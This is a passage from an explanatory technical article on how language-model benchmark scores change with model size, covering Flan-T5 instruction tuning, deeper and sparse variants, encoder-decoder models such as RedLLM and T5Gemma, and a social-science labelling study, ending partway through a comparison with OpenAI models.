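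Training on both zero-shot and few-shot prompts also helped more than training on only one kind. Including just 5% few-shot prompts in the mixture markedly improved zero-shot scores, and including at least 10% zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, especially in small models. They ran all these comparisons at 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a worse training collection would lower scores equally at all sizes or change how quickly scores rise with size.

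Instruction tuning also makes a model a better starting point for fine-tuning on a single task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 separately on a range of tasks, including five that Flan-T5 had not been trained on, such as medical inference and questions about biomedical research papers. Flan-T5 generally reached higher accuracy, and in fewer training steps. On some tasks with little training data, it was more accurate than fine-tuned T5 even without further training. Longpre and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 may therefore need less task-specific data. A curve of accuracy against size that used fine-tuned T5 at some sizes and fine-tuned Flan-T5 at others would mix the effect of instruction tuning with the effect of size.

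### A 3-billion-parameter model against one of 175 billion

Flan-T5 XL scored 50.3 zero-shot and 52.4 few-shot on MMLU, beating OPT-IML-Max 175B, which has 58 times as many parameters and scored 49.1 and 47.1. Flan-T5 XL also leads on few-shot BIG-Bench Hard, with 39.3 against 35.7. Iyer and colleagues made OPT-IML-Max by instruction-tuning OPT, Meta's open decoder-only family.

Size is far from the only difference between the two:

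- **Pretraining:** OPT learned to predict the next token from 180 billion unique tokens of web text, Reddit posts and other sources. T5 trained on about a trillion tokens of C4, mostly by filling gaps.
- **Architecture:** OPT is decoder-only, while T5 has both an encoder and a decoder.
- **Amount of tuning:** OPT-IML trained on about 2 billion tokens of instruction data, in 8,000 batches of 128 sequences. Zhou and colleagues used 200,000 batches of 32 for their models, which they say matches the number of examples used for Flan-T5. That is about six times as many sequences.
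- **Prompts:** the Flan templates vary the position of the instruction, the separators between examples and the way answer options appear.

The tasks differ less. Longpre and colleagues estimate that Flan 2022 includes 94% of OPT-IML's tasks, and they suspect that the templates and the mixture of prompt types account for most of the difference in tuning. They took OPT-IML's scores from Iyer and colleagues instead of retesting the model, so differences in testing may also affect the comparison.

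The comparison shows that a well-trained small model can beat a much larger one, but not how much size adds to accuracy. Comparing OPT-IML-Max models of different sizes is more useful for that. At 1.3, 30 and 175 billion parameters, they scored 34.9, 46.3 and 49.1 on zero-shot MMLU. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters fell from about 8 points to 4, so this family's scores also flattened, and at a lower level than Flan-T5's.

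Iyer and colleagues also report results for two 11-billion-parameter models built on T5. T0pp, which was tuned on an older collection without worked examples, scored 33.7 on few-shot MMLU. Flan-T5 XXL scored 54.9, 21 points higher despite being the same size.

### Model shape

Parameter counts also don't fully describe a model, because the same number of parameters can go into more layers or wider ones. Tay and colleagues compared the standard T5 models with deeper, narrower versions and found the standard sizes inefficient. The table gives SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning.

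| Standard model | Parameters | SuperGLUE | Deeper alternative | Parameters | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 223M | 69.8 | Small with 16 layers per stack | 134M | 69.5 |
| Large | 738M | 76.0 | Base with 36 layers | 621M | 75.6 |
| XL | 2.9B | 78.0 | Large with 36 layers | 1.1B | 79.3 |
| XXL | 11.3B | 79.2 | XL with 32 layers | 3.8B | 79.9 |

Tay and colleagues describe the saving at Base as 50%, but their parameter counts give 40%. The saving is over 60% at XL and XXL. They also tested a 24-layer version of Small on 12 more tasks, including summarisation and detecting toxic comments. This version matched or beat Base on 11 of them with 14% fewer parameters.

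Among the standard models, SuperGLUE scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in parameters up to Large, which has around 740 million, but by only about 3 from Large to XL. Some of this slowdown comes from how the standard T5 models grow, since they stop adding layers at Large. A 36-layer version of Large scores 3.4 points higher than the standard one with only 1.5 times as many parameters.

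The deeper models' scores also level off, but at a larger size. Going from 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters added only half a point. Higher scores were possible, since the original 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE. Tay and colleagues' models probably scored lower partly because they were pretrained on far fewer tokens than Google used for the released T5. A plateau in accuracy as parameters increase can therefore come from the models' shape or too little training, as well as from size itself.

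How far this applies to Flan-T5 is uncertain. Tay and colleagues' standard XL and XXL models use token representations no wider than Large's and put the extra parameters into other parts of each layer. Flan-T5 XL and XXL use wider representations, so their proportions are less extreme. They still have only 24 layers per stack, but nobody has tested deeper versions with the Flan-T5 recipe.

Deeper models are also harder to run in parallel, because each layer can start only after the previous one finishes, whereas many chips can share the work of a wide layer. Tay and colleagues found that adding layers stopped improving efficiency at about 32 to 36 layers.

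### Sparse models

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment separated parameter count from computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Adding experts therefore raises the total parameter count but barely changes the computation per token. The models in this experiment had 64 or 128 experts in every other layer and typically used one or two per token.

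The table compares the ordinary, or dense, models with one of the sparse designs, in which each expert processes the tokens that best match it. Computation is in billions of arithmetic operations per token.

| Computation | Dense parameters | Dense MMLU | Dense BIG-Bench Hard | Sparse parameters | Sparse MMLU | Sparse BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 80M | 28.7 | 29.1 | 0.3B | 34.1 | 29.2 |
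| 0.3 | 250M | 35.6 | 30.3 | 1.3B | 42.7 | 34.0 |
| 1.0 | 780M | 44.7 | 34.7 | 9.2B | 48.3 | 37.9 |
| 3.6 | 3B | 50.3 | 40.2 | 17.4B | 52.1 | 40.3 |

The sparse model scored higher on MMLU than the dense model in every comparison at equal computation. It looks worse when the models are compared by total parameters, because the sparse model with 9.2 billion scored 2 points below the dense one with 3 billion. Which design appears to scale better therefore depends on whether accuracy is plotted against parameters or computation.

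The benefit of extra experts also shrank as the models grew. On MMLU, it fell from 7.1 points at the second level of computation to 1.8 at the highest, where the BIG-Bench Hard scores were almost equal. In a separate test at Base size, adding experts helped at first and then made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because these sparse models were trained on the corpus of GLaM, another Google model, rather than on C4.

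Sparse models depended more on instruction tuning than dense ones. The strongest, Flan-ST 32B, has 259 billion parameters in total and uses about 2.3 times as much computation per token as Flan-T5 XXL. Tuning raised its MMLU score from chance (25.5) to 65.4. Another sparse model, Flan-Switch XXL, has more parameters (395 billion) but uses the same amount of computation as Flan-T5 XXL. It scored 55.6, only 3 points above the dense model.

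## Encoder-decoder models trained since 2025

Flan-T5's MMLU scores flatten as the models get larger, but this may not hold for encoder-decoder models built with current methods, because T5's design dates from 2019. Three Google studies from 2025, all with Biao Zhang as first author, tested newer encoder-decoder models at several sizes. One trained encoder-decoder models, named RedLLM, and decoder-only models from scratch under similar conditions. The other two converted Google's decoder-only Gemma models into encoder-decoder models, named T5Gemma and T5Gemma 2.

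### RedLLM

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained encoder-decoder and decoder-only models at about 150 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both designs used the same modern components and the same 1.6 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers. To keep the parameter counts about equal, the encoder-decoder models have fewer layers in each stack. At 8 billion parameters, they have 14 in the encoder and 14 in the decoder, compared with 32 in the decoder-only model. Both families get deeper and wider with each increase in size, whereas Flan-T5 stops adding layers at Large.

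The decoder-only models learned to predict every token in a 2,048-token passage, while the encoder-decoder models took the first 1,024 tokens as input and learned to predict only the other half. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the Flan collection and averaged each model's scores on 13 tasks, including MMLU, GSM8K and translation.

| Setting | Design | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
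|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, zero-shot | Encoder-decoder | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| | Decoder-only | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Untuned, few-shot | Encoder-decoder | 26.5 | 27.8 | 30.9 | 30.0 | 35.1 |
| | Decoder-only | 26.2 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 43.4 |
| Tuned, zero-shot | Encoder-decoder | 31.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
| | Decoder-only | 30.0 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
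| Tuned, few-shot | Encoder-decoder | 31.2 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| | Decoder-only | 30.1 | 41.6 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 59.0 |

Making the encoder-decoder model 50 times larger raised its zero-shot score by only 2 points before tuning, but by 28 points after tuning. The next table gives the gains after tuning, in points per tenfold increase in parameters.

| Step | Encoder-decoder, zero-shot | Encoder-decoder, few-shot | Decoder-only, zero-shot | Decoder-only, few-shot |
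|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M to 1B | 21 | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| 1B to 2B | 5 | 13 | 34 | 34 |
| 2B to 4B | 18 | 17 | 3 | 18 |
| 4B to 8B | 14 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 1B to 8B overall | 12 | 16 | 16 | 19 |

The gains from single steps are too noisy to interpret, because converting the gain from a doubling in size to a tenfold increase multiplies any error by more than three. From 1 to 8 billion parameters, the encoder-decoder gains are smaller than below 1 billion, but they don't collapse as Flan-T5's MMLU gains did above Large. The decoder-only gains show no consistent slowdown. The RedLLM models' more regular shape may help explain the difference from Flan-T5, but the two studies also used different pretraining data and averaged different tasks.

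### Perplexity and accuracy after tuning

Zhang and colleagues also fitted power laws to perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For the decoder-only models, the exponent for parameters was 0.17 on text from the training sources and 0.20 on Paloma, a separate collection covering more than 500 domains. At 0.17, a tenfold increase in size cuts the size-dependent part of perplexity by about a third. The exponents for training compute were 0.20 and 0.24, respectively. The researchers describe the encoder-decoder exponents as similar, so perplexity improved at about the same rate in both designs, but the decoder-only models had consistently lower perplexity at equal parameter counts.

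That advantage did not lead to higher accuracy after tuning. The 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model and the 4-billion-parameter decoder-only model had about the same perplexity. The encoder-decoder model scored 4 points lower few-shot and 8 points lower zero-shot before tuning, but 4 points higher few-shot and 5 points higher zero-shot afterward. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss score about the same, but their models shared a training objective and a design. Perplexity is evidently less reliable for comparing models that differ in both.

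One explanation is that the untuned encoder-decoder models were more capable than their test scores reflected. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder-only models scored better before tuning mainly because their pretraining was more like the tests. To a decoder-only model, a prompt followed by a short answer is like any other text to continue, whereas the encoder-decoder models had been pretrained only to continue a 1,024-token passage with another 1,024 tokens.

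Another explanation is that tuning let the encoder-decoder models benefit from bidirectional attention, in which each input token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. To test this, the researchers allowed the decoder-only models bidirectional attention over the input during tuning. Their zero-shot scores rose by 2 to 6 points at every size, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 63.0, above the encoder-decoder model's 59.7. Much of the benefit of having an encoder may therefore come from bidirectional attention, which a decoder-only model can also use.

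The tuned averages also combine tasks on which different designs did better. The encoder-decoder models did much better on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. The decoder-only models did better on the ARC science questions. This could be because ANLI depends on comparing two given texts and ARC on remembered facts, though the study did not test this. Several of the 13 tasks, including ARC and BoolQ, are also in the Flan collection, so the tuned average partly measures how well each design learns from training examples of the same task.

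On passages longer than 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, the decoder-only models' perplexity rose sharply, and it rose faster in the larger models. The encoder-decoder models' perplexity rose more gradually at every size, although on shorter passages it was often higher than that of the decoder-only models.

### T5Gemma

Training a new model for each size is expensive, and strong decoder-only models already exist. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, therefore converted models from the open-weight Gemma 2 family into encoder-decoder models. To make the 2B-2B model, they copied the weights of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 twice. One copy became the encoder, and they switched its attention from one-directional to bidirectional. The other became the decoder, and they added cross-attention to each of its layers so that output tokens could draw on the encoder's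 output. The cross-attention started from the weights of the existing attention layers.

The researchers then continued pretraining on up to 2 trillion tokens, though the converted models matched the originals after only tens of billions. For smaller sizes, the researchers first trained their own decoder-only models with roughly T5's proportions, called S, B, L and XL, and then converted them.

The table compares each converted model with the decoder-only model it came from. The pretrained and tuned scores are averages over different sets of tests, so only scores within the same stage are comparable.

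| Converted model | Parameters | Pretrained: original | Pretrained: converted | Tuned: original | Tuned: converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-S | 29M | 23.4 | 22.8 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| B-B | 113M | 26.7 | 26.9 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| L-L | 409M | 32.3 | 31.6 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| XL-XL | 1.6B | 39.7 | 39.5 | 23.5 | 30.7 |
| 2B-2B | 4.0B | 47.9 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 46.1 |
| 9B-9B | 16.7B | 61.7 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 64.5 |

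(Parameter counts leave out embeddings. Each original has about half as many parameters as the converted model. The tuned scores in the last two rows include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers.)

Between successive model sizes, from smallest to largest, the converted models' tuned scores rose by about 5, 8, 23, 38 and 30 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Most of this range therefore looks like the early and middle parts of an S-curve. The 38 is the least certain because that step goes from a model trained for the study to one made from an official Gemma 2 release. On SuperGLUE, where scores were already high, the gain per tenfold increase peaked at about 13 points between L-L and XL-XL, then fell to about 6.

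As with RedLLM, the encoder-decoder design helped much more after tuning than before. Some of the benefit could come from the extra pretraining. When the researchers trained the original 2B model on another 6 trillion tokens, its pretrained score rose from 47.9 to 48.6, still below the converted model's 49.7. Extra training therefore can't explain the whole gap before tuning, but the researchers did not report the same check for the larger gap after tuning.

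Bidirectional attention accounts for much of the difference after tuning. With supervised tuning, a version of 2B-2B whose encoder could attend only to earlier tokens scored 41.7, compared with 46.4 for the standard version. This was still higher than the original's 39.0, so something else about the conversion also helped.

Accuracy also grew faster with size in the converted models than in encoder-decoder models of the same architecture trained from scratch on 8 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch had pretrained scores 1.2 points higher at S-S and B-B, but the converted model scored 2.6 points higher at 2B-2B.

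Pretrained scores predicted tuned scores well across different sizes but poorly among models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.97 across all their T5Gemma experiments but averaged 0.42 within a single size. The overall figure is high mostly because larger models score higher both before and after tuning.

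### Encoder size against decoder size

Conversion also makes it possible to enlarge only the encoder or only the decoder. The 9B-2B model pairs the 9-billion-parameter encoder with the 2-billion-parameter decoder. Comparing 2B-2B with 9B-2B therefore shows the effect of a larger encoder, and comparing 9B-2B with 9B-9B shows the effect of a larger decoder. The table gives scores before instruction tuning.

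| Test | 2B-2B | 9B-2B | 9B-9B | Share of total gain from the larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 75.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 51.2 | 66.2 | 75.2 | 63% |
| MMLU | 46.8 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 55% |
| GSM8K | 41.7 | 48.7 | 72.8 | 23% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 51.9 | 51.6 | 74.7 | none |
| MATH-500 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 37.8 | none |
| Average of 17 tests | 52.0 | 57.3 | 66.3 | 37% |

BoolQ asks a yes-or-no question about a passage, so the task is mostly reading. The maths problems and BIG-Bench Hard require written reasoning, which the decoder has to produce. After tuning, enlarging only the encoder raised the average score from 46.1 to 50.6, about a quarter of the gain from enlarging both parts (to 64.5), and it still added almost nothing on BIG-Bench Hard.

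These shares depend on the order of the two steps, and the researchers did not test the 2B-9B model needed to measure them in the reverse order. The shares may also understate what the encoder adds. When the encoder and decoder have different widths, cross-attention can't reuse the old attention weights, so in 9B-2B it started from random values, and the model was still improving steadily during the extra pretraining.

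The older study *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* fitted loss as a function of encoder size and decoder size, with a different exponent for each, and found that total parameters alone could not predict it. T5Gemma provides an example of this for accuracy. Its 9B-2B model has 10.4 billion parameters and scored 50.6 after tuning, while the decoder-only Gemma 2 9B has 8.3 billion and scored 59.6.

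*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) also found that decoder size mattered more than encoder size, in a system where the encoder condenses a long text to a sixteenth of its length before passing it to the decoder. Enlarging the decoder from 4 to 8 billion parameters lowered pretraining loss much more than enlarging the encoder from 0.6 to 4 billion. Benchmark results were mixed, however. Even without compression, the 4-billion-parameter decoder beat the 8-billion one on several tests, so the larger decoder was not clearly the better model to begin with.

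### T5Gemma 2

Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) applied the conversion to Gemma 3 in *T5Gemma 2* and added image input and support for much longer texts. The three sizes are 270M-270M, 1B-1B and 4B-4B. The encoder and decoder share one embedding table, so the totals are about 370 million, 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, excluding the image component. In a test on an earlier 2B-2B model, sharing the table cut the parameter count by 10.5% and lowered the average score by only 0.1 points.

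The table gives average scores after tuning.

| Test group | Gemma 3 270M | T5Gemma 2 270M-270M | Gemma 3 1B | T5Gemma 2 1B-1B | Gemma 3 4B | T5Gemma 2 4B-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10.5 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Science, maths and code | 7.8 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 63.1 |
| Multilingual | 18.6 | 26.6 | 34.8 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 53.0 |
| Long texts | 8.2 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 30.1 | 50.1 | 62.5 |

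The encoder-decoder models lead in every group, but outside the long-text tests their lead is much smaller at 4B-4B than at the other sizes. Gemma 3 was tuned with both reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one's outputs, while T5Gemma 2 had only distillation, with much less compute. Its developers regard its tuned scores as a lower bound, but because the tuning differed, the gap at the smallest size, such as 36.5 against 1.9 on GSM8K, cannot be attributed entirely to the architecture.

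Tuning also changed the shape of the size curve on GSM8K. Before tuning, the three T5Gemma 2 models scored 1.7, 9.1 and 44.0, so the gain per tenfold increase in parameters rose from about 11 points between the two smaller models to 56 between the two larger ones. After tuning, they scored 36.5, 72.1 and 88.6, and the gain fell from about 54 points to 27. Tuning moved the models from the lower part of the S-curve to the upper part, so whether the effect of size appears to be growing or shrinking depends on whether the models have been tuned.

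The light tuning preserved some skills better than others. On long texts, the pretrained models' average score rose steadily with size (31.7, 43.8, 57.1), but after tuning, 1B-1B scored only 3 points above 270M-270M and did worse on two of the four tests.

Factual recall was a weak point even before tuning. On TriviaQA, 4B-4B scored 53.1 and Gemma 3 4B scored 65.7. On DROP, which asks questions about a supplied passage, the encoder-decoder model scored higher, 66.7 to 60.3. The first T5Gemma had a similar split, although 9B-9B came within 1.4 points of the model it was converted from on TriviaQA. The split fits the contrast between ANLI and ARC in the RedLLM study, but conversion involves additional training on a different objective, which could also affect recall.

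### What to hold equal

An encoder-decoder model has about twice as many parameters as a decoder-only model that uses the same amount of computation, as Fuzhao Xue also notes in a blog post. RedLLM's detailed results allow comparisons at equal parameters and at equal compute. All the models processed the same number of tokens, so a decoder-only model half the size of an encoder-decoder model needs roughly the same training compute. The next table averages the zero-shot and few-shot scores after tuning.

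| Encoder-decoder model | Score | Decoder-only, equal parameters | The same, bidirectional | Decoder-only, half the parameters | The same, bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 50.7 | 52.8 | 56.3 | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| 4B | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 52.8 | 56.3 |
| 8B | 60.5 | 58.6 | 62.8 | 55.9 | 57.0 |

At equal parameters, the encoder-decoder and standard decoder-only models score about the same, and the decoder-only models with bidirectional attention score higher. At roughly equal compute, the encoder-decoder models beat the standard decoder-only ones by 3 to 8 points. Giving the decoder-only models bidirectional attention removes most of that lead at 2 and 4 billion parameters but leaves 3.5 points at 8 billion.

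The models rank differently on perplexity. The decoder-only models were better at equal parameters and about equal at matched training compute. When Zhang and colleagues varied both model size and training length to find the lowest perplexity at each compute budget, the RedLLM models were slightly better at small budgets and the decoder-only models were better at larger ones. Pretraining results therefore favor a decoder-only design, but the accuracy of the tuned models for a given amount of inference compute is a good reason to choose encoder-decoder.

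The T5Gemma comparisons match models by the computation needed to run them, so the reported gains depend on allowing the encoder-decoder models twice the parameters. The scores of decoder-only models with equal parameter counts can be roughly estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest decoder-only scores, with size on a logarithmic scale. By this estimate, a decoder-only Gemma 2 with 4 billion parameters would score about 49 after tuning, 3 points more than T5Gemma 2B-2B. XL-XL would trail a decoder-only model of its size by about 4 points and L-L by about 1 point, while B-B and S-S would lead by 1 to 2 points. *Return of the Encoder* (2025) likewise argues that the choice of architecture matters more in smaller models.

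Computation is also only an approximate guide to speed, because an encoder can process all input tokens at once but a decoder has to run again for each output token. On GSM8K, 9B-2B took about as long per question as the decoder-only Gemma 2 2B, despite having about five times as many parameters. When speed is the constraint, it makes sense to compare models with the same response time, and 9B-2B looks good in that comparison. It looks poor against models with the same number of parameters, which is the comparison that makes sense when memory is limited.

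### Releases since T5Gemma 2

Google released both T5Gemma and T5Gemma 2 in several sizes. *T5Gemma* (Zhang, Suganthan and Hora, 2025) announced pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, and Hugging Face's documentation lists an extra size of about 2 billion parameters between L-L and XL-XL. In *T5Gemma 2*, Google announced only pretrained models, so anyone who wants to compare tuned sizes has to tune them first.

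No newer general-purpose encoder-decoder family with several sizes seems to have appeared in 2026. In October, *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used the three T5Gemma 2 sizes as its modern encoder-decoder models. In November, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) described the design as still largely confined to the T5 family.

Research on the design has continued at smaller scales. In *Block-Based Double Decoders*, Alexander, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that encoder-decoder models learn from only some of the tokens they process in training, a problem that also affected RedLLM. Their alternative uses two decoders and learns from every token. Its loss stayed close to that of decoder-only models across the sizes they tested and was much lower than that of standard encoder-decoder models. It also used at least two-thirds less computation per output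 token than decoder-only models.

The encoder-decoder design has done better in diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of hidden tokens over several steps instead of writing one token at a time. These models need more pretraining compute than ordinary ones to reach the same quality. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that replacing a decoder-only design with an encoder-decoder one cut this gap from 9.6 times to 7.8 times with blocks of 32 tokens, and from 5.9 to 4.6 times with blocks of 8. The design that uses compute better therefore depends on the training objective as well as on model size.

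## One set of social science tasks given to Flan-T5 and OpenAI models

Google's own researchers produced the Flan-T5 scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Ziems and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) ran the fullest outside test of the family to see whether language models could label text for computational social science, the study of society through large collections of text and other data. They gave the same tasks to all five Flan-T5 sizes, Flan-UL2 and OpenAI's models from ada, the smallest of the GPT-3 series, to GPT-4. Current models have long overtaken all of these, so the OpenAI scores are mainly of historical interest.

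The models classified texts zero-shot, with at most 500 items per task and, in most tasks, about equally many items for each label. The prompts listed the permitted answers, usually as lettered options. Every model got the same prompts, and the revised study used five wordings. The 2023 version of the study reports accuracy and the revised version reports macro-F1. Comparing the two can reveal when a model gave the same answer to almost every question.

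### Seven tasks, several shapes

The table gives macro-F1 scores from the revised version. The second column gives the score a model would get by always giving the same answer, if every label were equally common.

| Task (number of labels) | Always one answer | Small | Base | Large | XL | XXL | Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (2) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 53.2 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
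| Emotion (6) | 4.8 | 19.8 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| Discourse acts (7) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 21.5 | 33.6 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Figurative language (4) | 10.0 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 53.2 | 62.3 |
| Semantic change (2) | 33.3 | 33.5 | 41.0 | 56.9 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 41.6 |
| Humour (2) | 33.3 | 51.8 | 37.1 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 29.9 | 56.8 |
| Toxicity (2) | 33.3 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 34.0 | 48.2 |

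Scores on misinformation, where the model judges news articles by their headlines alone, rise with each increase in size, but by less each time. Emotion labelling improves greatly from Small to Base and then hardly at all. Scores on discourse acts, where the model labels Reddit comments with categories such as question, answer or disagreement, also rise with each increase in size. Telling idioms, metaphors, similes and sarcasm apart remains difficult until XL, where the score rises by 21 points.

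On the other three tasks, larger models aren't consistently more accurate. The semantic change task asks whether a word has the same sense in two texts, such as "impostor" in "impostor syndrome" and as an insult for a friend. Large does best, and XXL does only slightly better than Small. In the toxicity task, the model reads the first two messages of a discussion between Wikipedia editors and predicts whether it will turn nasty. No size does well, probably because two messages contain little evidence of what will follow.

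### Scores that a constant answer would produce

XXL's low scores on humour, toxicity and semantic change are easier to understand after working out what a constant answer earns. Suppose a task has *k* labels, equally common, and a model always picks the same one. Its precision on that label is 1/*k* and its recall is 1, so the F1 for that label is 2/(*k* + 1). Every other label has an F1 of 0. The average over all labels is therefore

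macro-F1 = 2/(*k*(*k* + 1))

A model that always gives the same label on a balanced task gets a macro-F1 of 33.3% with two labels, 16.7% with three and 3.6% with seven. Random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 50% on a balanced two-label task, so a model can score far below chance on macro-F1 while its accuracy stays at 50%.

Some of the published scores match these values exactly. Small scored 33.3 on misinformation with an accuracy of 50.0, and both Small and Base scored 16.7 on a three-label empathy task with an accuracy of 33.3. Even a model fine-tuned to predict whether a Reddit argument would change someone's mind scored 33.3 with an accuracy of 50.0, so it had apparently learned to give the same answer every time.

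XXL's results look similar. Its macro-F1 was 34.0 on toxicity and 36.3 on semantic change, with accuracies of 50.0 and 51.2. XXL probably gave one answer nearly every time, though this is inferred from the totals and Ziems and colleagues don't report it. The humour result is harder to explain. XXL's accuracy was 50.6, and its macro-F1 of 29.9 is too low to match that accuracy when there are only two possible answers, so the scoring or a change between the two versions must have lowered the figure further. With worked examples in the prompt, XXL scored about 35 on humour, which fits a near-constant answer.

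If XXL did collapse in this way, macro-F1 exaggerates how much worse it was than XL. On humour, accuracy fell by 8 points and macro-F1 by 27. On toxicity, accuracy fell by only 4 points, which could be sampling error. XXL may also still have been able to tell the cases apart. It may have given "toxic" a higher probability for the discussions that did turn toxic than for those that didn't, but always a lower probability than the other answer.

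The Reddit persuasion task has the opposite problem, because its apparent jump in ability at XXL is probably an artefact. From Small to XXL, the five sizes had macro-F1 scores of 9.2, 11.0, 11.3, 8.4 and 41.8. Their accuracies were 48.4, 55.3, 57.1, 53.0 and 53.5, which puts XXL within the range of the other four. Large's macro-F1 of 11.3 is impossible at 57% accuracy if only two labels count, but it would make sense if the average included about ten labels, most of which never occurred in the answer key. With three worked examples in the prompt, Small, Base and Large all scored about 55.

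### The average over 19 tasks

Nineteen tasks have scores for every Flan-T5 size. Averaging the published scores with equal weight for each task gives 20.4 for Small, 27.5 for Base, 34.5 for Large, 38.6 for XL and 43.8 for XXL. XXL has the best score on 12 tasks, XL on 4, Large on 2 and Small on 1. The largest model is therefore the best choice if one knows nothing else about the task, but a smaller one did better on 7 of the 19.

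From Small to XXL, the average rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Ziems and colleagues report a "median average task improvement" of 5.0 points for each order of magnitude. Using the median instead of the mean doesn't explain the difference, since the median task gained about 14 points per tenfold increase. The 5.0 may be the typical gain from one model to the next. The median gain between adjacent models, including from XXL to Flan-UL2, is 5.2 points, but each step multiplies the size by only two to four.

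Ziems and colleagues also describe the growth as nearly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in size would add about the same number of points. Readers can check this against the table, which gives results with and without the suspicious tasks. One of these is event detection, in which the model has to list every sentence in a story that reports a new event. The score rose from 1.0 at Large to 10.9 at XL and 41.8 at XXL, possibly in part because the larger models had learned to give answers in the right format.

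| Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters | Small to Base | Base to Large | Large to XL | XL to XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, all 19 tasks | 14 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Without event detection and Reddit persuasion | 16 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Also without humour, toxicity and semantic change | 21 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Accuracy, 18 tasks (2023 version) | 13 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

(The accuracy row leaves out event detection, which has only an F1 score.)

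In every row, the gains above Large are smaller than those below it, so the growth isn't quite logarithmic. The copies of the Flan-T5 models that Zhou and colleagues tuned also gained less on MMLU above Large. It is much less certain whether the slowdown continues from XL to XXL, because the gain for that step ranges from 4 to 11 points depending on which tasks are included. Dropping tasks after seeing their scores can also bias the curve, so the second and third rows are only a check on how much the first depends on the choice of tasks.

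Flan-UL2 averages 47.7, about 4 points more than XXL, and beats it on 13 of the 19 tasks. Nearly two-thirds of that lead comes from humour, toxicity and semantic change, the tasks on which XXL seems to have collapsed. Flan-UL2 also had a different pretraining objective, so its lead is poor evidence that accuracy keeps rising from 11 to 20 billion parameters.

*Do LLMs Understand Social Knowledge?* (Choi, Pei and colleagues, 2023) includes 58 tasks on humour, offensiveness, emotion, trustworthiness and other social factors. Flan-T5's scores on these tasks also rose with size, consistent with the overall averages. This collection shares some data with the earlier one, including sets of hateful posts and polite requests, so the two are not fully independent.

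### Worked examples change little on average

Ziems and colleagues also tested the Flan models with three and five worked examples in the prompt. They found the improvements "spotty and inconsistent". The table shows macro-F1 averaged over the 18 tasks that have scores in all three settings.

| Worked examples | Small | Base | Large | XL | XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 28.6 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
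| Three | 21.7 | 26.1 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| Five | 21.2 | 29.9 | 37.3 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

With five examples in the prompt, scores vary with model size almost as they do with none. With three, every size except Small scores lower, and XXL drops the most, so it barely beats XL.

Most of XXL's loss comes from two tasks. On discourse acts, it scored 50.6 with no examples, 3.6 with three and 43.4 with five. Large, XL and Flan-UL2 also scored 3.6 with three examples, which is the score for giving the same answer every time on a task with seven labels. On spotting grammatical features of Indian English, XXL scored 30.3 with no examples, 0.2 with three and 29.9 with five. A model is unlikely to understand a task with no examples or five but not with three, so the three-example prompts may have been at fault. Without those two tasks, XXL would lead XL by about 1 point with three examples and about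 3 points with none.

### OpenAI's models

Size seemed to matter much less for the OpenAI models. The next table shows average accuracy over 18 tasks in the 2023 version. Guessing would score about 31%.

| OpenAI model | Mean accuracy | Flan model | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | 32.5 | Flan-T5 Small | 31.1 |
| text-curie-001 | 32.6 | Flan-T5 Base | 37.7 |
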